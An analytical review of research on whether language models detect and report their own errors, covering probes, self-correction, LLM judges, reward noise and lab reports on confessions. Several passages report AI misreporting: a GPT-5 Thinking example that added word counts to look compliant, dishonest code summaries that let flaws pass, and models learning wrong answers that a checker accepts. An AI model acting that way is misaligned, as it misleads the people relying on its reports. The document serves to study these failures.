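Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence in each answer. A new prompt then showed Gemma the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, allowing only "Y" or "N". The errors arose naturally, and Gemma wrote no reasoning for its answers or verdicts.

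Gemma answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. It accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so C was 32% and the false-alarm rate F was 2%. The accuracy of its verdicts was therefore

0.755 × 0.98 + 0.245 × 0.32 ≈ 0.82

Accepting every answer would have been 75.5% accurate. Gemma's verdicts were only about 6 points more accurate, because it flagged fewer than one in ten answers although almost one in four was wrong.

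Kumaran and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive class and report a d′ of 1.67 and a criterion (c) of −1.34 for Gemma. With flagging as the positive class, c is +1.34, so Gemma was very reluctant to flag. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had nearly the same d′ (1.63) on 3,500 questions, but a c of only 0.83. It flagged 49.6% of its wrong answers and 5.0% of its correct ones.

After each model judged its own answer, the researchers asked it what it believed the correct answer was. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged, but also 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted. About a third of these changes produced the right answer, and overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

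### Replacing Gemma's errors with other wrong answers

For 1,929 of the questions, GPT-4o wrote three false answers: a plausible one, one that was easy to reject and one from an unrelated subject. Gemma judged these and its own answers, all labelled "The candidate's answer" instead of "Your answer".

| Wrong answer shown | C | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 41% | 1.78 | 1.14 |
| Plausible substitute | 69% | 2.57 | 0.78 |
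| Easy substitute | 89% | 3.07 | 0.33 |
| Unrelated substitute | 98% | 5.08 | 0.14 |

F was at most 3% in every condition. At most 8% of the substitutes happened to be correct, so the catch rates are more reliable than the values of d′ and c.

Gemma caught plausible substitutes far more often than its own errors, but its own errors come only from questions it got wrong, whereas the substitutes also appeared on questions it could answer. When Gemma replaced a substitute, its new answer was right 83–89% of the time, compared with about a third of the time when it replaced its own error. Much of the gap in C is therefore probably due to whether Gemma could answer the question.

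Kumaran and colleagues also interpret the fall in c as a weaker tendency to accept answers. But c can fall even if the judge's threshold stays fixed, because the midpoint from which c is measured moves up when wrong answers look more suspicious to the judge. F hardly changed, so Gemma may have used the same threshold throughout.

### The verdict forms before the question

The prompt had a line break after the answer, followed by the request to verify the answer. In these models, a token's activations can't depend on later tokens, so the activations at the line break can reflect the question and the answer but not the request.

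A probe on these activations at layer 30 predicted whether Gemma would accept or flag an answer with an AUROC of 0.986, so the verdict is largely formed before Gemma is asked for it. Among wrong answers alone, the probe's AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.715 for a combination of Gemma's stated confidence and the probability it had given to the answer's tokens.

This probe predicted Gemma's verdict on an answer rather than whether the answer was correct. Predicting which errors Gemma would flag doesn't show that Gemma had also detected the errors it accepted. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the activations contain more information about the model's accuracy than its stated confidence does, but this test can't establish that. The probe's score had a correlation of 0.46 with correctness, and the published rates imply a correlation of about 0.45 for the yes-or-no verdicts themselves.

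Another probe gives better evidence that the model has knowledge it doesn't express. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, its stated confidence and the other outward signals couldn't predict which changes would succeed (AUROC 0.475). A probe at the line break predicted this somewhat better (AUROC 0.614).

To test whether the activations affect the verdict, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages in 1,000 trials. This lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activations at one place at a time:

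| Restored activations | Best layer | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 |
| Line break after the answer | 30 | 0.89 |
| Token after the line break | None | No recovery |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 |

The line break alone restored about three quarters of the lost discrimination. The next token restored none of it, although a probe could predict the verdict from that token too.

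Ablating the line break in an undamaged run changed d′ by at most 0.06, so the model didn't depend on it. At layer 27, ablating the last token of the answer left a d′ of 0.82, and ablating both that token and the line break left 0.31. The two positions seem to carry overlapping copies of the signal. Qwen showed the same pattern.

These experiments show that the signal influences the verdict. Patching only restored the discrimination that Gemma normally has, so the experiments don't show that the signal could improve the verdict.

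### Errors inside a chain of thought

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for a similar signal in mathematics solutions. The errors were the models' own, and the reasoning was part of the answer rather than the verdict. The researchers trained a probe on 100 problems to estimate from the activations at the end of each solution whether the final answer was wrong.

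On 200 other problems, the probe's AUROC for Qwen2.5-3B was 0.95, compared with 0.72 for P(True) and 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. Stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. These figures suggest that the model's activations contained much more information about errors than its self-assessments did.

In cross-validation on the 100 training problems, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.98 for Qwen2.5-72B. On separate problems, it was 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85 for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

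Some of the probe's signal may reflect how hard a problem is rather than whether a solution contains a mistake. Yuan and colleagues checked this by comparing several solutions to the same problem. On 18 problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved only some of the time, the probe's average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for correct ones. For Qwen2.5-14B, the scores were much closer: 0.50 and 0.45.

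The probe was also poor at choosing between solutions to the same problem. When it selected one of 12 attempts by Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was 62%, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for a majority vote. At least one attempt was right for 88% of the problems. A probe that separates right from wrong solutions well across problems but poorly within a problem is probably relying heavily on the problem's difficulty.

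Difficulty could also explain why the probe worked so early. In an analysis of 89 problems, its AUROC was 0.79 after the first reasoning step and 0.80 at the end. A classifier based on word frequencies in the first step reached only 0.59, from which Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model conceals what it knows. But word frequencies capture little of a mathematical argument. In Villuri and colleagues' tests, simple measures of difficulty, such as the number of premises, predicted errors better than any probe applied before the answer.

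### Whether the signal is causal

Yuan and colleagues tried to use the signal to improve answers in four ways. They picked the best of several attempts, subtracted the probe's error direction from the activations during generation, asked the model to try again, and inserted activations from a correct solution into a new attempt.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
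| Subtract the error direction | 53% → 47–56% | 60% → 60–64% |
| Always try again | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Insert activations from a correct solution | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |
| Blend them equally with the original activations | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |

In contrast to the other results, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 33% to 47% when the error direction was subtracted on problems that the model sometimes solved. All its accuracies in that test are close to multiples of 1/15, so the gain may come from only two extra correct answers.

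Yuan and colleagues call the signal "diagnostic, not causal", while Kumaran and colleagues call theirs causal. The two findings are compatible because a signal can determine whether a model flags an answer without containing the information needed to correct it. Kumaran and colleagues restored activations belonging to the same answer and measured the verdict, while Yuan and colleagues tried to make the solution itself correct.

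The conclusion "not causal" is too broad, because none of the four interventions measured whether changing the error signal would change the model's verdict or stated confidence. Accuracy fell to 0% after blending, which suggests that the mixed activations disrupted the whole computation. That could happen whether or not the model normally uses the error signal.

Neither paper recorded activations while a model reasoned before giving a verdict. Chegini and colleagues found that suspicion rose token by token during such reasoning, but they measured it from the output probabilities. It isn't known whether written reasoning uses the signal at the line break or produces new evidence.

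### Training changes how the verdict uses what the model represents

Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, can change how information in the model affects its verdict. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six models of 4 to 12 billion parameters before and after post-training. The models gave one-word verdicts on texts the researcher supplied, not on their own answers.

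In one task, the models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true from false statements perfectly or almost perfectly in every model. But the answers of the base version of Apertus 1.5 8B had a d′ of −0.88, meaning that the model preferred "False" more strongly for true statements than for false ones. A misplaced threshold can't produce a negative d′, because moving the threshold doesn't change the ranking of the statements.

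After the first stage of post-training, in which the model imitates example answers, Apertus separated the statements perfectly. Laubrock then copied activations from the trained version into the base version at layer 16, only at the tokens after the statement, and this completely repaired the base version's answers. For OLMo 2 7B, post-training raised d′ from 0.80 to 3.10, but here it also changed how the model represented the statement itself.

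When the statements covered more varied facts, the model's knowledge was the main limit. For the base version of OLMo 2, the probe's d′ was only 2.15, and the model's own answers reached 1.79. Post-training barely changed them.

Post-training also made the models worse at judging whether a German text came from a person or an AI. It lowered d′ by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), although probes still separated the two kinds of text well. Word frequencies separated them about as well as the probes did, so the models were failing to use fairly ordinary clues.

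Laubrock trained OLMo 2 with and without about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. Including them raised the model's d′ on newspaper articles from about −0.1 to 2.2, but lowered it on chat messages from about 0 to −0.6, because the features that marked AI writing in news didn't mark it in chats. Teaching a model to report errors could go wrong in the same way if the signs of error differ between subjects.

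To test how far the criterion (c) can move without changing discrimination (d′), Laubrock also told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Across 72 comparisons, c moved by an average of 1.19 and d′ by 0.14. In 24 comparisons, c couldn't move because the model gave nearly every text the same verdict. In the 14 comparisons where verdicts varied enough under both statements, c always shifted reliably, while d′ did so in only three. Swapping the order of the two answer options moved c by 0.78 and d′ by 0.16.

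The stated share often moved the verdicts too far. In five of the six post-trained models, the preference for "AI" shifted 1.3 to 3.9 times as much as it would for an ideal observer who took the share at face value. In the base models, it shifted only 6–51% as much as it would for the ideal observer. Telling an assistant model what share of its answers is wrong might therefore make it flag far too many or far too few.

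### Missing knowledge and unreported knowledge

How much a model fails to report is easiest to measure when its threshold is extreme. Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them wrong. It accepted every one, so it caught no wrong conclusions (C = 0) and flagged no correct ones (F = 0). Yet the difference between its scores for "YES" and "NO" distinguished correct conclusions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.887.

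| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's direct verdicts | 50.0% |
| Its YES and NO scores with a fitted threshold | 81.0% |
| A probe on its activations | 89.8% |
| Its verdicts after extended reasoning | 90.2% |

Of the 50 points between the direct verdicts and perfect accuracy, about 31 came from the misplaced threshold. Another 9 came from information that the probe could read but the final scores didn't convey, and the probe couldn't recover the last 10 either. With extended reasoning, the published counts imply a C of about 82% and an F of about 1%. Reasoning therefore improved discrimination as well as moving the threshold, though the model may have worked out new information while reasoning instead of reporting what it already represented.

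The probe probably overstates how much checking the model had done. Its AUROC was still 0.817 without the premises, so some wrong conclusions must have looked implausible on their own. In a second task, the model had to judge where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid. It again accepted every answer, but the AUROC was only 0.54 for its scores and 0.58 for a probe. The model seems not to have worked out the ant's final position, so no threshold could reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

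Gemma's trivia verdicts are closer to ordinary self-judgement. Gemma missed about 69% of its errors, based on the more precise catch rate of 30.8% that Kumaran and colleagues give elsewhere in the paper. If signal detection theory fits and d′ stays at 1.67, lowering the threshold c from 1.34 to 0.67 would raise the catch rate (C) to 56% and the share of correct answers flagged (F) from about 1.5% to 6.6%. The accuracy of the verdicts would rise to 84%, the highest possible with that d′ and share of wrong answers. On this estimate, the lower threshold would catch a little over a third of the errors Gemma missed.

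Gemma's second answers suggest a smaller share. It changed 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted, which implies some doubt that didn't show in its verdicts. Counting those changes as flags would raise C to about 49%. However, the second answers often contained written reasoning, so some of the doubt may have arisen only during that reasoning. Only about 9% of all the wrong answers it had accepted became correct, so Gemma rarely had the right answer ready.

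Between a quarter and a little over a third of Gemma's missed errors therefore look like failures to report, and the rest look more like missing knowledge. This split is rough because lowering the threshold further could catch more errors, though with more false alarms. Some of the remaining errors might also be detectable from the activations. Testing this would require a probe trained on whether Gemma's answers were correct, but the published probes were trained on its verdicts and revisions.

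## Evidence from practical uses of the verdicts

How much a missed error or a false alarm matters depends on what happens after the verdict. A system might regenerate the answers it flags, withhold them, lower their scores, or use the verdicts to train a model. A judge with the same catch rate C and false-alarm rate F can help in one of these uses and do harm in another.

### Regenerating flagged answers

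Suppose a model tries again whenever it flags its own answer. A share h of its answers is wrong, and it flags C of those. If r is the chance that a second attempt repairs a flagged error, the second attempts add hCr to accuracy. (In the earlier formula for answering afresh, r was the chance of repeating a mistake.) The model also flags F of the 1 − h correct answers, and each of those has a chance d of being spoiled. So

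change in accuracy = hCr − (1 − h)Fd

Suppose 25% of answers are wrong (h), and the judge flags 60% of the wrong answers (C) and 10% of the correct ones (F). If the procedure corrects 40% of the flagged wrong answers (r) but makes 50% of the flagged correct answers wrong (d), accuracy rises by 6 − 3.75 = 2.25 percentage points. If C fell to 50% and F rose to 15%, the same procedure would lower accuracy by about 0.6 points, even though the judge would still be well above chance.

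Self-correction raises accuracy only if C/F is greater than (1 − h)d/(hr), which is 3.75 here. If only 10% of the answers were wrong, C would have to be more than 11 times F, and using the first judge would lower the model's accuracy by 2.1 points. Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% after second attempts, partly because its F was very low.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions*, had 29 open models revise their own answers without any new evidence. The tests were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and Corr2Cause (inferring causes from correlations). Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. Zhang reports the share of wrong answers repaired and the share of correct answers spoiled, which correspond to Cr and Fd:

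| Model and test | Correct at first | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 points |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The larger one changed a much smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones, but it still lost accuracy because it started with more than eight correct answers for every wrong one. At the smaller model's rates, revision would lower accuracy once initial accuracy passed 65%.

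Some of the smaller Llama's gain may come from fixing the format of its answers rather than finding errors. Its initial 17.4% is far below the model's usual score on GSM8K, and Zhang counted missing answers as wrong, so a second attempt that only fixed the format would look like a corrected error. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) ran six checks on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that format repair accounted for most of the apparent self-correction.

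Results from other tests are more favourable. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help* (2026), self-correction raised average scores on every benchmark. Models turned correct answers into wrong ones in at most 2.1% of all answers on one benchmark, but in up to 13.25% on two others. This share is (1 − h)Fd. If half of a model's first answers were correct, 13.25% of all answers would be more than a quarter of the correct ones.

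Second attempts may help stronger models less. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to fix. If so, r and h both fall as models improve.

Urging the model to reconsider doesn't seem to help. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least. Forceful instructions added more newly wrong answers than newly correct ones.

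Zhang also trained small classifiers to decide, from the first response alone, whether the model should revise it. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised every answer, and 86.0% when it revised only those the classifier selected. But on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using the classifier left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't show that every classifier was tested on separate examples.

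### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Suppose the judge gives a probability p that an answer is wrong. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed error. Flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed error)

If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag every answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed error, the threshold is 75%.

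The choice between the two judges with 84% accuracy described earlier depends on the same relative weights. In 100 answers, the first misses 8 errors and raises 8 false alarms, while the second misses 12 and raises 4. If a missed error counts nine times as much as a false alarm, their weighted totals are 80 and 112, so the first judge is better. If a false alarm counts three times as much as a missed error, the totals are 32 and 24, so the second is better.

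Regenerating an answer changes the expected accuracy by pr − (1 − p)d, so it is worthwhile when p is above d/(d + r), or 56% with the values used above. Zhang gives a more general formula that can weight a spoiled answer more heavily than a repaired one and can also account for the extra computation. If a spoiled answer counts double, the threshold rises to 71%, and the 2.25-point gain in the first example becomes the equivalent of a 1.5-point loss. Zhang's experiments weighted the two equally and ignored the extra computation.

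The rule works only if p is close to the true probability of error. A judge that reasons before scoring often gives scores near 0 or 1, so moving the threshold from 10% to 56% may change few verdicts. Averaging those scores with scores given without reasoning could produce more values in between, but labelled answers would still be needed to check how often answers scored at 10% are actually wrong.

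On a test that counts only correct answers, abstaining and answering wrongly both score zero, so missing an error doesn't lower the model's score. The rule then gives a threshold of 100%, and the model should always guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests that reward caution is not enough, and that the widely used benchmarks need to change their scoring. If a wrong answer lost as many points as a correct one gained, a model would score best by abstaining whenever it was more likely to be wrong than right.

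Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. If abstaining counts as flagging, Mythos 5.1 seems mostly to apply a more lenient criterion for accepting its own answers. That might suit someone who needs answers, but people who can't check them might prefer Mythos 5.

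### Grading with judges that accept almost everything

A grader's verdicts can be used to pick out individual bad answers or to estimate how many there are. Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate what share of a model's feedback on faulty student programs was valid, without paying people to check all of it.

The programs came from 69 assignments. Human experts spent about 200 hours labelling the feedback from the five writers that the researchers added to an earlier dataset. The six labelled writers produced 5,973 comments, of which 453 (7.6%) were invalid. Some of these suggested incorrect fixes, and others referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

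The 14 judges reasoned before giving their verdicts. The prompt told them to list the student's mistakes, compare the program with a corrected version, and write an analysis of each comment before marking it valid or invalid. Even so, most had an F below 4% and a C below 25%, as noted earlier, and more than a quarter of the invalid comments were marked valid by all 14.

Judges also disagreed about comments written by the same model. People found 92.8% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments valid, but the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. The lowest estimate was off by 17.6 points, the largest error by any single judge, even though the judges were generally lenient.

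A majority vote of the 14 judges was off by at most 14.8 points. Much of this error came from missing data, because 9.7% of the verdicts were absent or didn't match a comment. After the researchers repaired most of these verdicts, the largest error fell to 4.8 points, but the majority's C was still only 19.2%.

The first remedy was a veto, which marks a comment as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges flag it. This raised C to 30.9%, with an F of 4.5%, and cut the largest error to 2.8 points. Missing verdicts hardly affected the veto.

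The veto is much better at estimating how many comments are invalid than at identifying which ones. On all 5,973 comments, those rates imply about 140 correct flags and 248 false alarms. Together, the flags cover 6.5% of the comments, close to the 7.6% that are actually invalid, because the false alarms nearly offset the missed errors. But only 36% of the flags would be correct, and a teacher who relied on them would still pass on more than two thirds of the invalid comments.

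The second remedy was a regression that assumes each judge has a fixed C and F and each writer has a fixed error share. It estimates all 42 of these unknowns together from the 196 acceptance rates of 14 judges on 14 writers, using the human labels to anchor them. Without labels, its largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one writer reduced this to the same level as the best vote, and labels for five reduced it to 1.2 points.

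Jain and colleagues describe this as a twofold improvement on the veto, but the two figures don't seem directly comparable. The 1.2 is the average error from six tests, each with the regression fitted to five of the six labelled writers and tested on the remaining one, whereas the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six errors. The regression also doesn't identify which comments are invalid, so it is more useful to someone choosing a model than to a student.

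### Recovering the true error share

With one judge and one writer, the correction is the formula given earlier. If the judge flags a share q of the answers, then

h = (q − F)/(C − F)

The main example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses a judge that flags 70% of wrong answers (C) and 10% of correct ones (F). If this judge flags 22% of a model's answers, the true error share is (0.22 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10) = 20%. If it flags 34% of another model's answers, the true share is 40%. The flag rates differ by 12 points, although the true error shares differ by 20. This judge's flag rate equals the true error share only when 25% of the answers are wrong.

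C and F must be estimated from labelled answers, which makes the 20% estimate uncertain. With 100 labelled wrong answers and 100 labelled correct ones, its 95% interval runs from roughly 12% to 28%, no matter how many new answers the judge checks. If C were 40% instead of 70%, the interval would be about twice as wide.

Having a person label 200 randomly chosen answers, without using the judge, would give a narrower interval of about 14% to 26%. The paper derives when a judge is worth using for a fixed number of labels. A judge that is equally good on correct and wrong answers needs a C of at least 85% and an F of at most 15%, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are wrong. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, a similar benchmark.

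*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) cites a related limit from earlier work: when a judge is only as accurate as the model it judges, correction can at most halve the number of labels needed. Self-judgement may often be close to this case, as it was with Gemma's trivia answers.

The correction would save more labels if the same rates could be used for many models. It stays valid when the share of wrong answers changes, as long as C and F stay the same. But Fiedler found that C and F can change with the model that wrote the answers. When Gemma 4 31B judged answers to biology questions, C − F was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5's. In simulations with a gap of 0.3 between two models, using one model's rates for both made the comparison less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. Reusing old rates is especially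 unsafe when a model judges its own answers, because a new version changes both the writer and the judge.

### Rewarding a model in training

Verdicts can also shape the model itself. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each problem, a checker decides which ones earn a reward, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors by such checkers. They treat "correct" as the positive class, so their false positives are accepted errors. These are three of the checkers in the terms used here:

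| Checker | Answers judged | C | F | C − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that compare final answers | MATH-500 problems | 100% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| A language model | MATH-500 problems | 66.4% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score answers | Sets with planted errors | 98.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so it leaned towards accepting, like Jain and colleagues' judges. AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Leniency is therefore common but not universal. AceMath's C may make it look better at catching errors than it is, since planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones, but this wouldn't explain why it rejected so many correct answers.

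In this kind of training, C − F determines how much the model can learn from the rewards. A correct answer receives a reward with probability 1 − F and a wrong answer with probability 1 − C, a difference of C − F. The usual methods compare each answer's reward with the average for its group, so only this difference matters. If it is zero, the model learns nothing from the rewards, and if it is negative, wrong answers are rewarded more often than correct ones.

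A model can still learn when C − F is small. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes C − F about 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

The balance between the two errors also matters. In coding experiments with C − F at 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most of the checker's mistakes were false alarms and 14.6 when most were missed errors, compared with 20.8 with a perfect checker. A false alarm withholds a reward the model had earned, while a missed error encourages a wrong answer.

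The averages also assume the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but that training can stall or collapse if the model learns to produce a kind of wrong answer that the checker reliably accepts. Rates measured before training may not reveal this risk, because the answers change as the model learns.

Some methods train a model without an outside checker by rewarding it for agreeing with its own most common answer. In one study, only 37% of these majority answers were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were right. This is because most answers were wrong and rarely matched the majority, so they usually received no reward. But when the majority was wrong, every correct answer also went unrewarded, a false-alarm rate of 100% on those problems.

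In one long run with such rewards, the average reward kept rising while the share of rewards that were right fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps. In another study, which pooled three models, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, though their average accuracy held steady or rose. In one case, outside labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

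### Self-checks in laboratories' reports

AI labs have begun to train and test models on reporting their own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only on honesty, and admitting a failure never lowers the reward for the main answer.

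In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model added word counts to its sentences to make them appear to comply, but reported in its confession that it hadn't met the requirement. Confessions mainly cover whether the model followed instructions, though some tests were designed to produce hallucinations.

OpenAI's post reports an average false-negative probability of 4.4%, where a false negative means that the model fails to comply and then does not confess. Read literally, this is a share of all cases, h(1 − C), so the share of failures the model confessed to depends on how often it failed. That share would be 91% if the model failed in half of the cases, but only 56% if it failed in a tenth of them. The post also defines false positives as confessions after a compliant answer, but its text gives no rate for them.

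Almost all the missed failures happened because the model was genuinely confused, for example because the instructions were ambiguous or it hadn't noticed a mistake. Rewarding honesty can make a model more willing to report what it knows, but it can't give the model the knowledge it needs to recognise an error. Confessions also worked when the main answer involved no chain of thought.

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* announcement reports that the model was about four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, the test asked the model to summarise a coding session that contained flaws. Because the figure is relative, the change in C depends on how many flaws the predecessor missed. If it missed 60%, C rose from 40% to 85%, but if it missed 8%, C rose only from 92% to 98%.

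Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a later, absolute figure from Anthropic's June system card, a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. If every session in that test contained a flaw, these rates would imply a C of about 95% and 35%, respectively. A model that reported flaws in every session would score even better, so measuring F would also require sessions with sound code.
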